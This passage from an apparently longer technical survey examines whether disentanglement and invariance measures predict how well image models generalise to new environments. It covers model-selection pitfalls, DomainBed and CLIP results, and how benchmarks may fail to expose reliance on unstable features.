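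High-scoring encoders may instead generalise better simply because their features contain more information. In the robot-finger study, DCI and MIG were also strongly correlated with how accurately trees predicted the factors on ordinary test images. If an encoder barely records the cube's rotation, a predictor will estimate rotation badly in every colour, including the colours it trained on. Joshi and colleagues found that DCI can fall merely because a factor is hard to predict.

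The older evidence on learning speed has the same ambiguity. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues trained 3,600 models to solve visual puzzles using features from 360 encoders, and found that disentangled features let the models learn from fewer examples. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with weakly supervised encoders. When trained on few examples, models did much better on the puzzles if their encoders reconstructed images more accurately. Accurate reconstruction requires features that retain a lot of information, so disentanglement may not have caused the faster learning.

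One way to check is to compute the correlation between score and held-out error after accounting for error on familiar images. If a is the correlation between score and held-out error, b the correlation between score and familiar error, and r the correlation between the two errors, then the partial correlation is

(a − b·r) / √((1 − b²)(1 − r²))

If a is −0.70, b is −0.80 and r is 0.80, the partial correlation is only −0.17, so nearly all of the apparent benefit would come from the encoders already being better on familiar images. Papers that report a link between disentanglement and generalisation should include the partial correlation.

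The same check would be useful for a recent robotics result. *GDLAM* (2026) describes a model that learns a compact code for robot actions and divides it into four groups of features. The model had much higher disentanglement scores than the alternatives, and its error rose least in new conditions. But it also had the lowest error in familiar conditions, and the comparison covers only a handful of models.

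The robot-finger study suggests that how information is arranged in the features matters, as well as what information they contain, since trees and neural networks produced different results from the same features.

### What a correlation across models leaves open

Even a strong correlation doesn't establish that making a representation more disentangled will make it generalise better, because something else may improve both. In the robot-finger study, the highly disentangled encoders were the weakly supervised ones, which were trained on pairs of images. That training might also have improved other properties of their features that help generalisation. If so, pooling them with the unsupervised encoders could produce a correlation even if disentanglement had no effect within either group.

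The training data can also affect both a model's score and how well it generalises. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) reports that adding more colours to the training data made features for predicting shape more disentangled, but features for predicting colour less so. A study that pooled models trained on different data would have to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the data.

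A correlation also doesn't measure how large the errors will be. It depends on differences between encoders, so it can be high even when every encoder fails. For a robot that must handle a new object, the best encoder's error matters more than whether the scores rank the encoders correctly.

A cleaner test would be to take one good encoder, rotate its features by different amounts, and train the same predictor on each version using only red cubes. Rotation is reversible, so every version would contain the same information, and any difference in error on the other colours would have to come from how the features mix the factors.

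## Whether invariance measures predict performance under natural domain shifts

When a hospital replaces its scanner or a wildlife camera moves to another forest, many factors change at once and nobody has a full list of them. Researchers therefore test models on environments they have collected, such as hospitals, cameras or styles of image. The usual procedure is:

1. Set aside all the data from one environment.
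2. Train models with several different settings on the other environments.
3. Choose one model without looking at the environment set aside.
4. Measure its accuracy there.
5. Repeat with each environment set aside in turn, and report the average and the lowest accuracy.

Average accuracy can hide a complete failure in one environment. Accuracies of 73%, 73% and 10%, for example, average 52%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes this pattern for standard methods on the coloured digits. The gap between the worst and the median accuracy stayed wide after adding another environment where colour usually matched the label, but nearly closed after adding one where it usually did not.

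DomainBed and WILDS are two widely used collections of datasets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which has two datasets of altered digits and five of collected images. One of these five, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. WILDS covers shifts that occur in real use. It includes Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from different hospitals.

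### Choosing a model without the test environment

Suppose a researcher trains three versions of a tumour detector on images from hospitals A and B, and sets aside images from hospital C. The table shows each version's accuracy in percent.

| Version | New images from A and B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 70 |
| 2 | 90 | 78 |
| 3 | 88 | 74 |

Choosing by the results from A and B selects version 1, which is 70% accurate at C. Choosing by the results from C selects version 2, which is 78% accurate there. The training method is the same, and the extra 8 points come from information nobody would have before the detector reached hospital C.

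Chance inflates the result further. If 20 versions are all truly 70% accurate at C and the researcher tests each on a different 100 images, the best score will typically be about 78%. Testing the chosen version on new images from C removes this second error but not the first.

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments on the coloured digits, the advantage of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) over ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data, depended on which data they used to choose each method's settings. When they used data from the training environments, IRM's accuracy averaged 51.8% over the three environments, compared with 52.0% for ordinary training. When they used data from the test environment, IRM averaged 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%.

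Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried holding out each training environment in turn and choosing the settings that did best on average. This resembles the real problem more closely, but it lowered the average accuracy of ordinary training across all seven datasets from 67.0% to 63.8%. Most of the loss came from the coloured digits, which have only two training environments, so each trial model could learn from only one. They conclude that a training method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

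### Ordinary training against invariant training

DomainBed compared nine methods using the same network architectures and the same number of tuning attempts for each, training 45,900 networks in total. Several of the methods train features to pass one of the invariance tests described earlier. The table shows average accuracy in percent over the seven datasets.

| Method | What it tries to equalise across environments | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen on test environment |
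|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | Means and covariances of the features | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| MMD | Distribution of the features | 66.8 | 69.4 |
| C-DANN | Distribution of the features within each class | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | Best classifier for the features | 66.0 | 69.2 |

No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point, whichever rule was used to choose settings. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They credit larger networks, more varied training images and careful tuning for this result, and note that the other methods might gain from the same techniques.

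The experiment compared methods that aim for invariant features. It didn't measure whether the features were invariant, so it can't show whether models with more stable features did better.

Five years later, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, still describe variants of IRM as often failing to beat well-tuned ordinary training. They offer an explanation for large networks. IRMv1 penalises the squared slope of the loss in each environment, and for any loss that can't be negative,

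slope² ≤ 2 · L · loss

where L limits how fast the slope can change. If L is 1 and the loss is 0.01, the squared slope is at most 0.02, whichever features the network uses. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly by relying on colour therefore pays almost no penalty. Their own version of the penalty simulates more varied environments, and it did better than other IRM variants in their experiments.

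### The comparison with pretrained models

Most recent work starts from a large pretrained encoder such as CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on DomainBed's five collected datasets with a version of CLIP. Before any further training, they computed the cosine similarity between each test image's features and CLIP's features for a caption naming the correct class. They called images with a similarity of at least 0.21 well aligned. They excluded images with very low scores, many of which were mislabeled, and images with very high scores, which often contained the label as text. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

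| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with no further training | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary training | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the test environment | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CORAL still does no better than ordinary training. MIRO and CLIPood do much better, but they work by keeping the model close to its pretrained state, not by making features match across environments. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings each method's developers recommended, so their comparison is less strictly controlled than the 2020 one.

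Alignment predicted accuracy well even after further training. The accuracy of one strong method ranged from almost zero on the least aligned images to almost perfect on the most aligned. Alignment is therefore a property of the representation that predicts performance under natural shifts, but it measures how well the encoder already recognised the object, not whether its features are invariant. Computing it also requires the correct label.

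Ordinary training sometimes improves a pretrained model instead of damaging it. In *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025), it raised average accuracy on the same five datasets from 70.3% to 74.3%, and the paper's own method reached 79.0%.

Some of these datasets leave little room for improvement. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% on PACS from a linear classifier on the features of a large CLIP model, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training in DomainBed. With a smaller CLIP model, letting the classifier use information about the image's style raised accuracy only from 96.70% to 96.79%.

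*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that forcing a pretrained encoder to be invariant can erase useful features it learned from many styles of image. Its method instead trains CLIP to recognise an image's style while keeping classification separate from style.

### Measuring the features as well as the accuracy

In 2023, Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, trained one encoder on many small classification tasks, each with its own linear classifier. They added two penalties. One encourages each classifier to use few features, and the other encourages different classifiers to use the same ones:

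penalty = α · (average size of the weights) + β · (entropy of the features' shares of the total weight)

Suppose two tasks depend on an object's size. If one classifier uses feature 1 for size and the other uses a copy in feature 2, with equal weights, each feature has half the total weight and the entropy is 1 bit. If both use feature 1, the entropy is zero. The second penalty therefore discourages duplicate features.

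On synthetic images with known factors, the penalties raised DCI disentanglement from 17 to 70 out of 100 on dSprites and from 44 to 88 on Shapes3D. Accuracy on familiar data changed little. In a test with three true factors, DCI was 28 without penalties, 72 with the sparsity penalty alone and 99 with both penalties.

Fumero and colleagues then tried the method on six datasets whose test data differ from their training data. The table gives test accuracy in percent for five of them. Waterbirds contains land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, and its row gives accuracy only for land birds on water, the group with the lowest accuracy under ordinary training.

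| Dataset | Ordinary training | Sparse and shared features |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Waterbirds, land birds on water | 52.1 | 73.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 74.1 |

On the sixth, a set of online comments, average accuracy was about the same, but accuracy for the worst demographic group was higher. The averages for ordinary training on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home are identical to DomainBed's, which suggests they are published results, not a new run under the same conditions. The large gain for land birds on water is more convincing than the gains of one to three points on those datasets.

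The evidence that disentanglement caused these gains is indirect. Nobody has labels for all the factors in a tissue image, so Fumero and colleagues could not compute DCI on the collected data. They also point out that a single true set of factors may not exist for such data. The same penalties improved DCI on synthetic images and accuracy on real ones, but they could have improved accuracy by limiting how many features each classifier used, and that alone might explain the gains.

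Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, did measure invariance on real data. Their method, ACIA, is for cases where the label causes the input, as when a tumour changes how tissue looks. It first learns features that may still depend on the hospital, then learns a second set from which it tries to remove that dependence. They report three measures, all of which are better when lower:

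- **Environment independence:** the mutual information between the second set of features and the hospital, given the class
- **Low-level invariance:** how much the first set of features varies between hospitals
- **Intervention robustness:** how much the predicted probabilities change when someone intervenes on the input

The table shows their results on Camelyon17 for ACIA, the two most accurate baselines and CORAL.

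| Method | Accuracy (%) | Environment independence | Low-level invariance | Intervention robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIA | 84.4 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| LECI | 65.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| ACTIR | 60.5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| CORAL | 41.0 | 1.62 | 2.45 | 1.01 |

ACIA is 19 points more accurate than LECI, although LECI has the better environment independence and the other two measures barely differ. Invariance therefore can't explain most of the gap. On the coloured digits, a method called DANN had almost perfect environment independence (0.03) but only 45% accuracy.

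Among the methods tested on Camelyon17, those with better invariance tend to have higher accuracy. Two baselines have identical values in every column, which may be a mistake. Counting them once leaves ten methods, and the rank correlation between accuracy and better invariance is 0.50 for environment independence, 0.67 for low-level invariance and 0.71 for intervention robustness. With ten methods, a correlation needs to be about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. ACIA's training also directly penalises quantities related to these measures, which partly explains its good scores.

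The accuracy comparison has problems too. CORAL's 41% on a two-class task is worse than always giving the more common answer. Behnam and Wang did not include ordinary training as a baseline. Fumero and colleagues found that it scored 70.3% on Camelyon17, higher than every baseline in the ACIA comparison. Behnam and Wang's text also gives ACIA's accuracy as 87%, not 84.4%. The 19-point lead is therefore weak evidence that the method itself is so much better.

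A stronger test would be to compute the invariance measures for many models trained on the same hospitals, then use partial correlations, as in the previous section, to check whether the measures predict accuracy at a new hospital. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses partial correlations to compare language models' results across unfamiliar test sets.

### Datasets that can't expose unstable features

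Methods that find stable features can only show an advantage if the unstable ones fail in the test environment. Suppose shape gives the correct label for 75% of digits everywhere, and colour gives it for 90% in training. Some models follow shape on every image, some follow colour, and some follow colour on half the images. Their accuracy, in percent, would be:

| Images decided by colour | Training | Test where colour is 85% reliable | Test where colour is 10% reliable |
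|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Half | 82.5 | 80 | 42.5 |
| All | 90 | 85 | 10 |

In the first test environment, colour is less reliable than in training but still predicts better than shape. Relying on colour therefore raises accuracy in both training and test, so ordinary training would rank first. The ranking reverses only when colour is less than 75% reliable.

*Accuracy on the Line* found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tend to have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data. This held for a wide range of models and datasets, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, though the correlation was weaker on Camelyon17. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this correlation is a sign of an unsuitable test. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals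 reliance on an unstable feature, and show that the correlation disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked show the correlation.

If they are right, the near-tie in DomainBed is weak evidence about whether stable features help, because relying on unstable ones may not have hurt performance on most of its datasets. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) used datasets where unstable features clearly do harm, and found much larger differences. Its method beat ordinary training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 points on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. But methods that match feature distributions did poorly, some worse than ordinary training. They had access to a few unlabelled images from the test environment, which DomainBed's methods don't.

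Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The model would be accurate at any hospital whose images include treated patients, but could miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

A dataset's average can hide groups of images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for such groups and found them in widely used benchmarks. Some made up more than half of the test set.

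The opposite pattern doesn't prove that a test is good either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and nuisance features together can be enough to destroy the positive relation. Researchers who want to test for stable features therefore need an independent reason to think an unstable feature changes, such as knowing that a hospital photographs patients before treatment.

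### Test styles in the pretraining data

A sketch isn't a new environment for an encoder that has already seen millions of sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) investigated how much this matters for CLIP. The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches and paintings) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort about 200 million more. At least 7.9% of the web images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet, the older standard training set.

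CLIP trained from scratch on 57 million natural images did noticeably worse on renditions, such as sketches and paintings, than CLIP trained on the unsorted web images. Much of the usual model's success with renditions therefore comes from having seen others like them in training. Earlier work had removed only near-copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

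The problem also affects smaller pretrained models. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) finds that pretrained weights can leak information about the test environment. Training from scratch would avoid this, but datasets like PACS are too small for that, so the paper suggests using encoders pretrained without labels. It also recommends testing each trained model in several new environments instead of one.

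### Replies from those who use the benchmarks

The main argument for the existing datasets is the breadth of the evidence in *Accuracy on the Line*. If better accuracy on familiar data usually brings better accuracy elsewhere, then raising accuracy on familiar data is a sensible way to prepare for most shifts, and a dataset that shows this pattern may represent common conditions. Salaudeen and colleagues don't deny that such shifts are common, but they object to using these datasets as evidence that a model doesn't rely on unstable features.

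Overlap with pretraining data also matters less to someone who only wants a working classifier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect labelled cartoons, and they suggested testing across hospitals or cities as a more realistic alternative. Teterwak and colleagues defend using CLIP despite the overlap because people use such models in practice. They also found that having a similar image in the pretraining data only weakly predicted accuracy after further training.

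The researchers expect that pretraining will still not be enough in some specialised environments, and they think better training methods are still worth developing. The best methods they tested beat ordinary training by about 10 points on poorly aligned images. On the wildlife camera images in Terra Incognita, CLIPood was 58.5% accurate, while a model whose training included images from the test camera locations reached 92.4%.
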